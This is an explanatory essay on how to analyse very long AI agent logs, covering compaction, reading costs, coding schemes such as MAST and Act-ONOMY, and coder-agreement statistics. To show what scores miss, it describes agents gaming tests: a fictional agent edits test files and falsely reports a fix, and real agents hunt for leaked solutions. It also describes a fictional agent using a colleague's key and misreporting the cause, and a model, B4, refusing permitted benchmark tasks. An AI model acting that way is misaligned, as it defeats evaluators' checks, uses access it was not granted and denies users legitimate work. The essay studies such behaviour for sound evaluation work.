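# Systematic analysis of very long AI agent logs: coding schemes, coder agreement and automated review

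## What an agent log records and why reading one takes a method

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is an application that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back in, until the task ends or the run reaches a limit. It acts through tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. A log records all of this, and after hours or weeks of work it contains thousands of steps. Anyone who wants to know how the agent reached its result, and whether to trust that result, has to work from the log.

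*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes log analysis as a way to turn unstructured logs into structured data that researchers can use to answer a question. The guide draws on the practice of several evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do.

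### The anatomy of a log

The excerpt below is fictional and much shorter than a real one. A user has asked an agent to find out why a sales report shows wrong totals for March, fix the program, and leave the test files alone.

| Point in the run | Output of the model | What the log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | The instruction, with the rule about test files |
| Turn 1 | Reasoning: look at the code first. Tool call: open the report program | 412 lines of code |
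| Turn 2 | Reasoning: late-evening sales may land on the wrong day. Tool call: run the tests | 38 tests pass, 2 fail; 900 lines of output |
| Turn 3 | Tool call: start a sub-agent to search the project's history for the faulty change | The sub-agent's three-sentence answer; its own 60 turns sit elsewhere in the log |
| Compaction | A 200-word summary: probable time-zone fault, two tests still failing | The summary replaces the earlier text, rule about test files included |
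| Turn 4 | Reasoning: the failing tests expect outdated totals. Tool call: change the totals in the test file | File saved |
| Turn 5 | Tool call: run the tests | 40 tests pass |
| Turn 6 | Closing message: fault repaired, all tests pass | Score: pass |

The program still gives wrong totals, since the agent never touched it. The score is a pass all the same.

The row marked "compaction" records the agent replacing its accumulated material with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Agents do this when the material outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text a model accepts in one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that most deployed agents then continue from the summary alone, even though the full history stays in storage. A reader of the log can therefore see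 more than the model could at turn 4. A reader who compares that turn only with the original instruction will see a broken rule, but will miss that the rule had already dropped out of the model's input during compaction. Breaking a rule that is in the input and losing the rule in compaction are different failures that need different fixes.

Sub-agents complicate the record similarly, because each works from its own context. *QwenGyre* (2026) examines one real run in which an agent wrote a Python software library. The run included 636 requests to the model, 1,347 distinct messages and five calls to sub-agents. If an analyst joined the conversations end to end, some outputs would appear to respond to messages that were never in the model's input.

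Log formats deal with this by storing typed events instead of one running text. The log format of Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, has separate entries for model calls, tool calls, errors, limits and scores, grouped into nested spans (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.event*). But even a "full" record has gaps. Inspect's entry for a command run inside the test environment keeps only 100 lines of output, so the log would keep all 900 lines of turn 2 only if the tool-call entry also held them.

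### The arithmetic of reading

Suppose that a token is worth 0.75 words and that a person reads 250 words a minute. Both figures are assumptions, and both suit ordinary prose better than code or error messages. The time needed is then

hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60),

which comes to 20,000 tokens an hour. A log of one million tokens holds 750,000 words and takes 50 hours, more than a working week, with no time for taking notes or going back.

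Collections of logs become too long to read in full much sooner than single logs do. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 research runs with 92 million tokens of message text. The average run would take about four hours to read, and the whole set about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time reading. Including the surrounding data fields would raise the total to 136 million tokens.

Some very large token counts for agent logs overstate how much there is to read, because they count the same text many times. At every call the agent sends the model the earlier conversation again, so a log that stores each input in full repeats that text. In a run of 100 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the distinct text is 100,000 tokens, but the stored inputs add up to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that removing such repeats, together with better compression,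 shrank typical agent logs about tenfold, and longer ones by more. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model. That is 52,000 tokens a turn, so the count probably includes the repeats. If the context grew evenly and the agent never compacted it, the distinct text would be about 104,000 tokens, which would take about five hours to read, compared with 400 hours for the full count.

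The text that remains is still of several kinds. In the real-world runs examined in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), tool results took up the largest share of the context, so a reader spends most of the time on file contents and command output and relatively little on the agent's own words. The example run in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) has almost 13 million tokens and would take about 650 hours to read at the rate above. The reader also needs subject expertise and has to connect events that lie far apart, as the paper stresses, and the supply of such readers does not grow with the volume of logs.

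### What a final score leaves out

Most benchmarks for agents report only the share of tasks passed, without examining the logs, so very different runs can get the same score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from published evaluations. In one, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% by installing missing Python packages, so part of the apparent weakness had come from a broken environment. Passes can mislead too. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair real software faults, some agents looked up the repair in the project's later history. Scores also don't reflect unsuccessful attempts to find a leaked solution, as when OpenAI's model o3 searched a task's metadata for one. And an agent that ruins its own work and then recovers gets the same credit as one that made no mistakes.

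A useful worked example comes from UK AISI, which in 2025 examined the logs of nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. These were "capture the flag" exercises, where the agent has to break into a system and submit a hidden string. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs, many with logs of more than 10,000 words. The agents had a command line, a Python tool, two tools for taking compiled programs apart and a tool for submitting the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever the model didn't call a tool, the software inserted a message urging it to continue.

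Newer models did better on the usual measure, the number of tasks solved, and the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The team then read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, measured the length and composition of all the logs, and ran targeted checks with phrase searches and a language model.

The largest fault was visible in the length of the logs. About 30% of the runs of one model, which AISI labels B4, were around 800 messages long, and in those runs 95% of the model's messages were a variant of a refusal. The model mostly entered the refusals through the submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that B4's score on those runs does not show whether it could do the tasks, and said it could not tell how many more tasks B4 would have solved had it tried.

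Other models gave up more gradually. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models from the same developer declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60% of their messages. The same three made tool calls in fewer than 75% of their messages, though every message was supposed to include one. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that two agents did so in fewer than 50%. A model from the other developer wrote a farewell letter that began "My dearest friend".

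The B4 finding is well supported because a phrase search and the message counts agree. The rates of giving up are less certain because they rest on a subset of the runs and on a language model's labels, which the team only spot-checked. The results also depend on the unit of counting. The language-model checks, which measured the share of messages on selected tasks, rarely flagged model B5, yet the phrase search found an explicit refusal in 10% of its runs and a usage-policy warning in 31%. These results can both be true because one method counts messages and the other counts runs. The rates don't describe current systems, as the newest model in the study dates from May 2025.

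One check on 90 failed runs cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 runs would have cost roughly £2,100, and probably less, because solved runs tend to be shorter.

### The case for log analysis as a requirement

Kirgis and colleagues generalize from such findings. They argue that people who act on a benchmark score infer first that the agent has a capability, then that the capability is useful in practice, and then that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without the score changing. They call the first a matter of internal validity and the second a matter of external validity, and they treat safety separately because an agent can reach a correct result through harmful steps.

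They define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the rules, the tools and the standing instructions to the model. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, including the grader's own instructions and decision. This division helps an evaluator decide which parts of the record to read for a given question. The execution may be enough to show whether an agent can write a working test. Deciding whether turn 4 in the excerpt was cheating also requires the inputs, especially the rule that went missing.

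Their own demonstration uses τ-bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine answer keys contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the 13-model average of pass^5 (the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so they were close to impossible as graded. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, which makes errors that lower scores much easier to find than errors that raise them. Still, a separate team at Amazon had reviewed the benchmark and reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks.

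Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. The first is that better benchmarks would solve the problem. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and the record so far supports this. The second is that only outcomes count. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a success that came from a lucky shortcut is a poor predictor. The third and strongest is that long logs require language models as readers, which is expensive and means that those models need evaluating too. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is plausible, but they argue it more than they test it, and their own figures on automated reviewers are mixed.

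### Terms and order of work

A *code* is a short label for a kind of behaviour. An analyst attaches codes to *segments*, which can be messages, turns, phases or whole runs. The *codebook* is the full set of codes, each with a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples. A *scanner* is any automated check that runs over logs, from a fixed phrase search to a language model answering a question about them. A *judge* is a language model that assigns codes or scores to segments. A *rubric* is the set of written instructions and definitions the judge applies.

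The analyst first chooses a question and reads some logs by hand, a step Dubois and colleagues warn against rushing. The analyst then divides the logs into segments. AISI got more reliable results from single messages than from whole logs, but a judge that receives only one message cannot know what the user forbade in an earlier one.

The next step is to define the codes. A coder can easily tell from the turn itself whether "changes a test file" applies, but for "breaks an instruction" the coder must decide whether a rule still binds the agent after compaction has removed it. People, scanners or judges then apply the codes, and at least two coders independently label some of the same segments to see how far they agree. Agreement shows that the definitions are usable, but it does not show validity, which means that a code measures what it is meant to measure. For example, two coders could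 both label turn 4 as deceit and be wrong.

The next step is to estimate the errors of whatever did most of the labelling. On τ-bench, GPT-5 as judge flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of them. Its *precision*, the share of flags that were right, was 23/35, or 0.66. The reviewers had found 25 faulty tasks in all, so its *recall*, the share of real cases that it caught, was 23/25, or 0.92. Reporting the judge's raw count would have put the share of faulty tasks in the benchmark at 70% instead of 50%.

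Interpretation begins only after this. Kirgis and colleagues advise first counting how often the behaviour occurs in passed and in failed runs, since a shortcut that appears only in failures cannot have inflated the score. The analyst can then compute a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the behaviour divided by the rate without it. If agents succeed in 30% of the runs where they repeat a failed command and in 60% of the others, the ratio is 0.5. The repetition could be halving the chance of success, or hard tasks could be causing both the repetition and the failure, and it takes an experiment to tell the two explanations apart.

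## How a coding scheme is built from agent logs

People who build coding schemes for agent logs borrow mainly from content analysis, grounded theory and thematic analysis, three methods that social scientists have used for decades to sort interviews, newspapers and field notes into countable categories. Whichever method they follow, they have to decide which logs to read and what stretch of log a code applies to before they write any codes.

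### Choosing the segment

Suppose an agent has to copy a database backup to a storage server. The first attempt fails with "access denied", and the agent repeats the identical command forty times before trying anything else. A coder who labels each turn records forty failed retries, while one who labels episodes, meaning continuous stretches of work on one problem, records one episode of failed retries. A coder who labels whole runs records only that retrying occurred, and would record the same for a run with a single retry.

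This choice can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each make ten runs of 50 turns. Agent A retries 40 times in one run and never in the other nine, while Agent B retries twice in a row in every run.

| Segment | Agent A | Agent B | Which agent looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 40 of 500 (8%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | A, by a factor of two |
| Episode | 1 | 10 | B, by a factor of ten |
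| Run | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | B, by a factor of ten |

Turns, episodes and runs are all correct counts, but they answer different questions. Turns show how much computation was wasted, episodes show how often an agent gets stuck, and runs show how many tasks are affected. It is a mistake to use one count to answer a different question, or to treat forty turns with a single cause as forty independent observations. A statistical test that treats them as independent will make chance differences between agents look significant far too often.

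*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies failures described in research papers and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each segment is a "failure episode", a piece of evidence about one occurrence of one fault. The team merged repeated descriptions of the same event and kept distinct faults separate. On GitHub, 467 fault reports and proposed code changes yielded 1,196 episodes, and 301 of the 467 contained more than one. Because episodes from the same source can be dependent, the team estimated uncertainty by resampling whole code repositories as well as single episodes.

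Some codes make sense at only one level. A tool timeout is visible in one tool call, but the type of refusal may depend on the whole run. Dubois and colleagues' check for refusals separated critical refusals, where the agent persistently refuses and never attempts the task, from partial refusals, where it shows some refusal but still makes meaningful progress. A single refusing message fits both definitions, so they labelled whole runs.

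Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote the standard textbook on content analysis, distinguishes the recording unit, which receives the code, from the context unit, which the coder may consult when choosing the code. In an agent log, the recording unit can therefore be a single turn even if the coder needs to see everything the model had received up to that point. A codebook for logs should specify both units.

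Some studies ask coders for the one step at which a failed run went wrong. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators gave every step of a coding run a stage label, such as installing dependencies or patching. For failed runs, they then worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the error. On the 15% of runs that two people annotated independently, agreement on the step where the run went wrong had a kappa of 0.73. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) But the expert annotators in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disagreed on the step in up to about 60% of cases.

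The two figures come from different measures, so they don't contradict each other. *CodeTracer*'s annotators also had unusual help: a failing test to start from, a reference solution, and access to the original environment. Without such help, several steps may be defensible answers, and a code that allows only one step hides this.

### Choosing which logs to read closely

A random sample of logs shows what an ordinary run looks like, and it is the only part of the reading that can be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. But it often misses rare behaviour. If something happens in 2% of runs, there is a 55% chance (0.98^30) that a random sample of 30 logs will contain no example of it.

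Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest adding deliberately chosen logs. The obvious way to choose is by outcome, taking some passes, some failures, and some tasks where repeated attempts got very different scores. They also recommend covering a range of lengths, because agents may behave very differently in long runs than in short ones. Tool errors and runs that ended near a limit can indicate a broken environment. An agent may have found a shortcut if it succeeds in suspiciously few steps, or if it solves hard tasks but fails easy ones.

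An analyst with 1,000 runs might read 50 logs: 20 chosen at random, 10 failures, 5 of the longest runs, 5 with the most tool errors, 5 that nearly hit a limit and 5 of the shortest successes. If four of the five short successes used shortcuts, the codebook needs a code for shortcuts. The share of all successes that used shortcuts remains unknown, because the analyst picked those five logs for looking suspicious.

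Dubois and colleagues advise reading some logs in full and, for others, only the start and end or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. This works well for runs of 50 turns. In a run that lasts for days, the start and end are a tiny part of the work, so the reader should also sample random stretches from the middle.

### Three methods with different aims

Content analysis is meant to produce counts that other researchers could reproduce. The analyst typically fixes the categories and rules in advance, trains the coders, has them work separately and measures how much they agree. The method suits questions such as "how often do agents edit test files?", but it will miss any behaviour that the codebook has no category for.

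It is essential that coders work separately. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which cites Krippendorff for its procedure, three annotators discussed every uncertain log until they all agreed. This is a sensible way to produce final labels, but it is not evidence that the annotators would have agreed without discussion.

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory in 1967. The researcher starts without fixed categories, alternates between collecting and analysing material, and aims to develop a theory that explains what is going on. Kathy Charmaz later developed a version in which the researcher constructs the categories instead of discovering them.

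Thematic analysis, as Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described it in 2006, is a method for finding patterns of meaning relevant to a question, without having to produce a theory. The analyst reads the material, codes it, groups the codes into themes, checks the themes against the material, defines them and writes up the analysis. In later work, Braun and Clarke rejected agreement between coders as a test of quality for their version because they regard coding as interpretation by a particular analyst. A log study that cites them but also presents a high kappa as proof of quality mixes two standards and should explain why.

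The methods work well together for agent logs. Researchers can develop the codes inductively, as in grounded theory or thematic analysis, and then apply the finished codebook under the stricter rules of content analysis.

Grounded theory needs a closer look because the two schemes discussed below both claim it as their method. In the version by Strauss and Juliet Corbin it has three kinds of coding:

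- *Open coding* means going through the material line by line and naming what is there.
- *Axial coding* relates the resulting categories to one another, by asking under what conditions something happens and with what results.
- *Selective coding* picks a core category and organises the others around it. *Medication supply chain resilience during disasters*, a study that follows Strauss and Corbin, lists their criteria for the core: among other things it should be central, recur in the data, connect with other categories and account for much of the variation.

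Not everyone uses all of these steps. *Decision Making from the Experience of Orthognathic Surgery Patients* uses open and selective coding but not axial coding, and Charmaz's own sequence is initial, focused and theoretical coding. *Liberating parents from guilt* is a closer precedent for logs than most because it analyzed messages that parents posted online. Its open codes included "informing other parents" and "warning of inappropriate practices".

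The analyst uses *constant comparison* at every stage. This means comparing pieces of data with each other, then data with categories, and finally categories with each other and with broader concepts (Charmaz, quoted in *Sport Administrators' Perspectives on Advancing Safe Sport*). *Memos* are dated notes on what the comparisons suggested and why a code changed.

*Saturation* tells the analyst when to stop. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turned it into a calculation, which *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of aged care homes, lays out:

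new information = new codes in the latest batch / codes in the initial batch × 100%.

Suppose the first ten logs produce 40 codes, the next five add six, and the five after that add one. The new codes fall from 15% to 2.5% of the original 40. The analyst stops because 2.5% is below the usual threshold of 5%.

How soon saturation occurs depends heavily on how varied the material is. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a set of 60 fairly similar interviews in which themes reached saturation by the twelfth, whereas a study across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews. Logs of one agent on one benchmark are likely to saturate early too, but that would reflect the benchmark and give no reason to expect the codes to be complete for other logs.

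### From a trace to a codebook entry

Here is the backup run again, with open codes.

| Turn | What the log contains | Open codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the files and finds the backup | Locates file |
| 2 | Upload command; "access denied" | Attempts upload |
| 3 | Reasoning: probably a temporary fault. Same command; "access denied" | Guesses cause without checking; repeats failed command |
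| 4–42 | Same command and same answer, 39 times | Repeats failed command |
| 43 | The agent opens the settings and finds that its access key has expired | Investigates cause |
| 44 | It finds a colleague's key in a shared folder and uploads with that | Uses another person's key |
| 45 | Closing message: backup uploaded after a brief connection problem | Gives wrong cause; omits the key |

The codes describe actions and leave out motives. Two coders can check the log for "uses another person's key", but to apply "steals credentials" they would also have to agree about intent and permission.

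Comparing logs helps the analyst refine the codes. In a second log, an agent whose download timed out tries again with a longer time limit. This agent also repeats a failed command, but with a change, so the analyst needs to narrow the code. The analyst might also write a memo asking whether a long series of retries usually follows an unchecked guess about the cause. To find out, the analyst would next read more logs with many tool errors. Grounded theorists call this way of choosing what to read next theoretical sampling.

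Axial coding would link the guess (a condition) to the retries, and the retries to the borrowed key and the inaccurate report (consequences). "Acting on an unchecked guess" might then be the core category. A single log can suggest this chain but can't establish it. Because the explanation is neat, analysts have reason to look for counterexamples, such as logs in which the agent checked its guess and still borrowed a key.

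The first codebook entry might look like this.

| Field | Version 1 |
|---|---|
| Name | Unchanged retry |
| Definition | The agent repeats a failed action without changing the action or anything it depends on |
| Segment | Episode, from the first repeat until the agent changes its approach, succeeds or drops the problem |
| Include | Identical commands; commands that differ only in spacing or comments |
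| Exclude | Retries with a new argument, tool or setting |
| Example | Turns 3 to 42 of the backup run |
| Borderline cases | An unrelated action between two retries, such as checking the date, does not end the episode |

A later log contains an episode that version 1 covers even though the agent did the right thing. The agent requests data from a web service, which replies that it has received too many requests and that the agent should try again in 60 seconds. The agent waits 60 seconds, sends the identical request and gets the data.

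Li and colleagues merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy, and kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis. The retry after a requested wait looks like the forty useless retries, but it must be excluded from their code because it has a different cause and needs no remedy.

| Field | Version 2, changed parts |
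|---|---|
| Definition | Adds: "and without evidence in the log that the same action could now succeed" |
| Exclude | Adds: retries after a wait that the error message asked for; regular checks on whether a long job has finished |
| Borderline cases | Adds: a retry made sooner than the message asked counts; the agent's own unsupported guess that a fault is temporary is not evidence |

Under the last rule, the code still covers turns 3 to 42. The analyst also has to recode the logs that were coded with version 1, as Li and colleagues did after every change, or the final counts will mix two definitions.

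Much of the work goes into writing boundary rules of this kind. Li and colleagues classify a bad choice of tool as a planning error if the agent made it in the plan, and malformed arguments for the right tool as an execution error. They count a service outage as external, wrong arguments as the agent's fault, and a malformed reply that the agent also failed to check as mixed. In their pilot, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4. After they refined the codebook and its boundary rules, kappa between two coders was 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the source and the type of label. The second coder had also received separate training, which may explain part of the improvement.

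### MAST: fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

The best-known scheme built from logs is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They derived it from 150 traces of five systems in which several language-model agents work together. The traces were more than 15,000 lines long, and each of the six annotators spent over 20 hours on them. The team used theoretical sampling, open coding, constant comparison and memos, and continued until further traces added nothing new. MAST has 14 codes in three groups.

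| Group | Codes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
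| Verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

The team then tested agreement in three rounds of five traces each, revising the definitions between rounds and spending about ten hours resolving disagreements. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. This is high, but the sample was small and the coders had just spent hours aligning their views. If a coder answers yes or no for each of the 14 codes, five traces give only 70 decisions, many of them an easy "no". The team's kappa of 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the scheme is more informative.

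MAST's link to grounded theory is looser than the list of techniques suggests. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis with language models, places it among works that sort observations into categories without adding an interpretive explanation. That seems right, since MAST doesn't offer a theory of why agent teams fail. The lack of a theory matters little for counting failures.

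A more serious limit is that MAST codes only failures, which Cemri and colleagues define as not meeting the task's objective. The backup run met its objective, so it counts as a success under that definition, and the analysis leaves out the forty retries, the borrowed key and the misleading report.

Leaving out successful runs also makes it hard to tell which codes explain failure. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), for example, applies MAST to failed runs only. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examined both kinds and found incorrect verification in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful runs of the model GPT-OSS-120B. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. An analyst who had read only the failures would have ranked the problem as worse in GPT-OSS-120B without noticing that it distinguishes failed runs from successful ones less well in that model.

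### Act-ONOMY: a vocabulary for everything an agent does

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a scheme for describing what agents do, whether or not they succeed. It has three levels, with 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and executing), 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. For example, the action "executing" includes the sub-action "terminating", which includes the leaf category "submitting the result".

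A language model extracted 780 sentences describing agent behaviour from 35 research papers. The team set aside 116 sentences from seven papers for testing and dropped 99 from eight off-topic papers, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. The team drew its first codebook, which had six actions, from an existing theoretical framework, so the scheme was never purely inductive. The language model then matched each sentence to a code or proposed a new one, and six authors accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded its suggestions. The number of actions rose to 13, then fell to 11 and then 10 as the team merged overlapping codes.

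Agreement between coders rose after they wrote explicit boundary rules. Before the final revision, two authors separately coded 15 sentences and reached a kappa of 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They discussed the unclear definitions for about an hour and a half and wrote the rules, then reached 0.87 and 0.72 on 20 new sentences. Twenty sentences are too few to test the whole scheme, because even if each had belonged to a different sub-action, more than half of the 46 sub-actions would have gone untested.

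Agreement was lower on real logs. For 90 quotations from agent runs, two human coders reached 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for leaf categories. They gave the same leaf label in only 30% of cases. The ten actions are therefore usable for logs, but counts of individual leaf categories are not yet dependable, and Gao and colleagues likewise limit their claim to comparisons at the top level. (They also tested agreement between three language models, which belongs with the measurement of agreement.)

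Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit low-level behaviour that appears only in logs. Their figures suggest that this happens. Reflecting makes up 10.8% of the behaviour descriptions in a larger set of 211 papers, but only 0.8%, 3.7% and 4.7% of the labelled behaviour in logs of three agents. Executing makes up at most about a tenth of the descriptions, but between 17% and 30% of the behaviour in the logs. The size of these gaps is uncertain because a language model assigned all the labels and a sentence in a paper is not the same unit as an action in a log. Some of the examples also do not resemble agent logs. The one for overriding another agent's decision describes a clinician overruling a treatment that an AI had recommended.

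Li and colleagues found a similar gap for failures. Planning failures made up 8.1% of their cases from papers and 0.7% of those from GitHub, while failures of external tools and services made up 2.8% of the cases from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub. They caution that each source makes different failures visible, so the GitHub figures shouldn't simply be taken as the true ones. Programmers report a broken connection because they can see and fix it, but a poor plan may never appear in a fault report. Still, a codebook drawn from papers alone is likely to have many codes for the agent's thinking and too few for failures of tools and services.

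Act-ONOMY adds a way to compare successful and failed runs using the same labels. In one failed run of a coding agent, the team used the labels to identify a sequence in which the agent noted that it could not test its repair and submitted it anyway. The team then looked for this sequence in 32 further runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in three, so the possible link between the sequence and failure is a hypothesis worth testing on more logs.

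The vocabulary is also limited by being descriptive. A coder using it would probably class the agent's use of the colleague's key in turn 44 as issuing a command, like any other upload. The coder would need a separate code to record whether the agent was entitled to use the key.

### Moving a scheme to runs that last for days

Most evidence on how well a coding scheme works on other kinds of systems comes from applying MAST to them. Li and colleagues judged that MAST had no code for 39 of 50 random episodes from their GitHub collection. The collection includes single agents and faulty infrastructure, which MAST was not meant to cover. They also note that MAST is more fine-grained than their own scheme where agents have to coordinate.

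Adaptations of MAST show where it has gaps. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies MAST to single agents that operate a computer. The paper keeps codes such as disobeying the task and stopping too early, removes role violations, and redefines communication failures between agents as failures to carry information from one step to the next. It also adds codes for misreading the screen and for verification over long tasks. *MAADBench* (2026) adds codes for reasoning errors, susceptibility to deception, and early errors that spread to later steps.

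*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three MAST codes (step repetition, lost history and conversation reset) have no counterpart among agents that belong to different parties and keep their own private context. These agents' failures require new codes instead, such as one for when nobody discovers a capability that another agent has. A zero for one of the inapplicable codes would mean only that the failure could not occur, and *Ask Your Advisor* gives the same warning about codes that require agents to communicate.

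Longer runs create further problems even if the type of system stays the same. Suppose a failure has a 0.1% chance of occurring at each turn, independently of other turns. It will appear in about 5% of runs of 50 turns and in more than 99% of runs of 5,000 turns. A yes-or-no code per run that separated agents well on a benchmark would be "yes" for nearly every long run. The analyst has to count episodes instead, or use rates per hour or per thousand turns, and the results can't be compared with the published ones.

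Some definitions also stop working in long runs. Losing conversation history looks like a malfunction in a short run, but an agent that works for days compacts its context routinely, so coders have to record what was lost and whether it mattered. Repeating a step may be a sensible check in an overnight job. "Stopping too early" depends on a defined end and "failure" on a fixed objective, but a user in an open setting may change the goal on the second day. Recovery needs its own codes, because an agent that works for a week will make mistakes, and the important difference may be how long those mistakes last.

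A cautious way to transfer a scheme is to test it on a few dozen segments from the new setting, giving coders an "other" option and having them write down a reason each time they use it. If coders choose "other" for 5% of segments, the scheme needs small additions. If they choose it for most segments, as Li and colleagues' test of MAST suggests they would for some systems, it is better to return to open coding. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automatically derives new codes for every system from its own traces, keeping only the three broad headings of system, role and subject area fixed. Codes derived this way fit each system better, but two systems with different codes can be compared only under the headings they share.

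## Measuring whether coders agree

Two people who apply the same codebook to the same log will disagree about some segments. If they disagree often, the counts depend on who did the coding, and an apparent difference between two agents may come from the coders. Several statistics measure how well the coders' labels match.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the number of segments that both coders gave the same code, divided by the number they both labelled. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 episodes is an unchanged retry. Both answer yes for 35 and no for 45, so they agree on 80%.

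Some of that agreement would occur even if the coders ignored the log and answered at random. The first coder answers yes 40% of the time and the second 50%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 50% of episodes. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means that the coders covered 60% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A negative kappa means that they agreed less often than chance would predict.

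Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. For ordered codes, such as a severity score from 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. With the commonly used quadratic weights, a one-point gap counts 1 and a four-point gap counts 16.

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to more than two coders. If n coders label each segment and n_ij of them give segment i the code j, the agreement on that segment is the share of coder pairs that match:

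P_i = Σ_j n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Fleiss' kappa has the same form as Cohen's, but P_o is the average over all segments of P_i, the share of coder pairs that agree on segment i, and P_e is the sum of the squares of each code's share of all labels. Suppose three coders label ten segments. They all answer no for six and yes for two, and they split two to one on the other two, with a yes majority on one and a no majority on the other. A split segment has one matching pair out of three, so P_o is (8 + 2/3) / 10 = 0.87. Nine of the 30 labels are yes, so P_e is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is 0.68.

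Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same segment, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. The analyst chooses how to score the distance between two codes, so the same formula works for unordered codes, rankings and numbers. It also works when some labels are missing. In the example with ten segments, alpha is 0.69, slightly above Fleiss' kappa because alpha corrects for small samples.

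| Statistic | Coders | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or several compared in pairs | Any, but with no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Unordered; ordered if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number for every segment | Unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Unordered, ordered or numerical |

If a segment can receive several codes at once, the analyst should treat each code as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate agreement for each one. An average over all codes can hide a code that coders apply inconsistently.

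Krippendorff recommends relying on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, whose scale is widely used, are more lenient and call anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Both sets of thresholds are conventions, and neither accounts for how common the behaviour is, which strongly affects kappa.

### When the behaviour is rare

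Most behaviour people look for in agent logs is rare. Suppose two coders search 1,000 log segments for attempts to tamper with a test. The table shows two possible results.

| | Half of the flags shared | No flags shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders flag | 10 | 0 |
| Only the first flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 970 | 980 |
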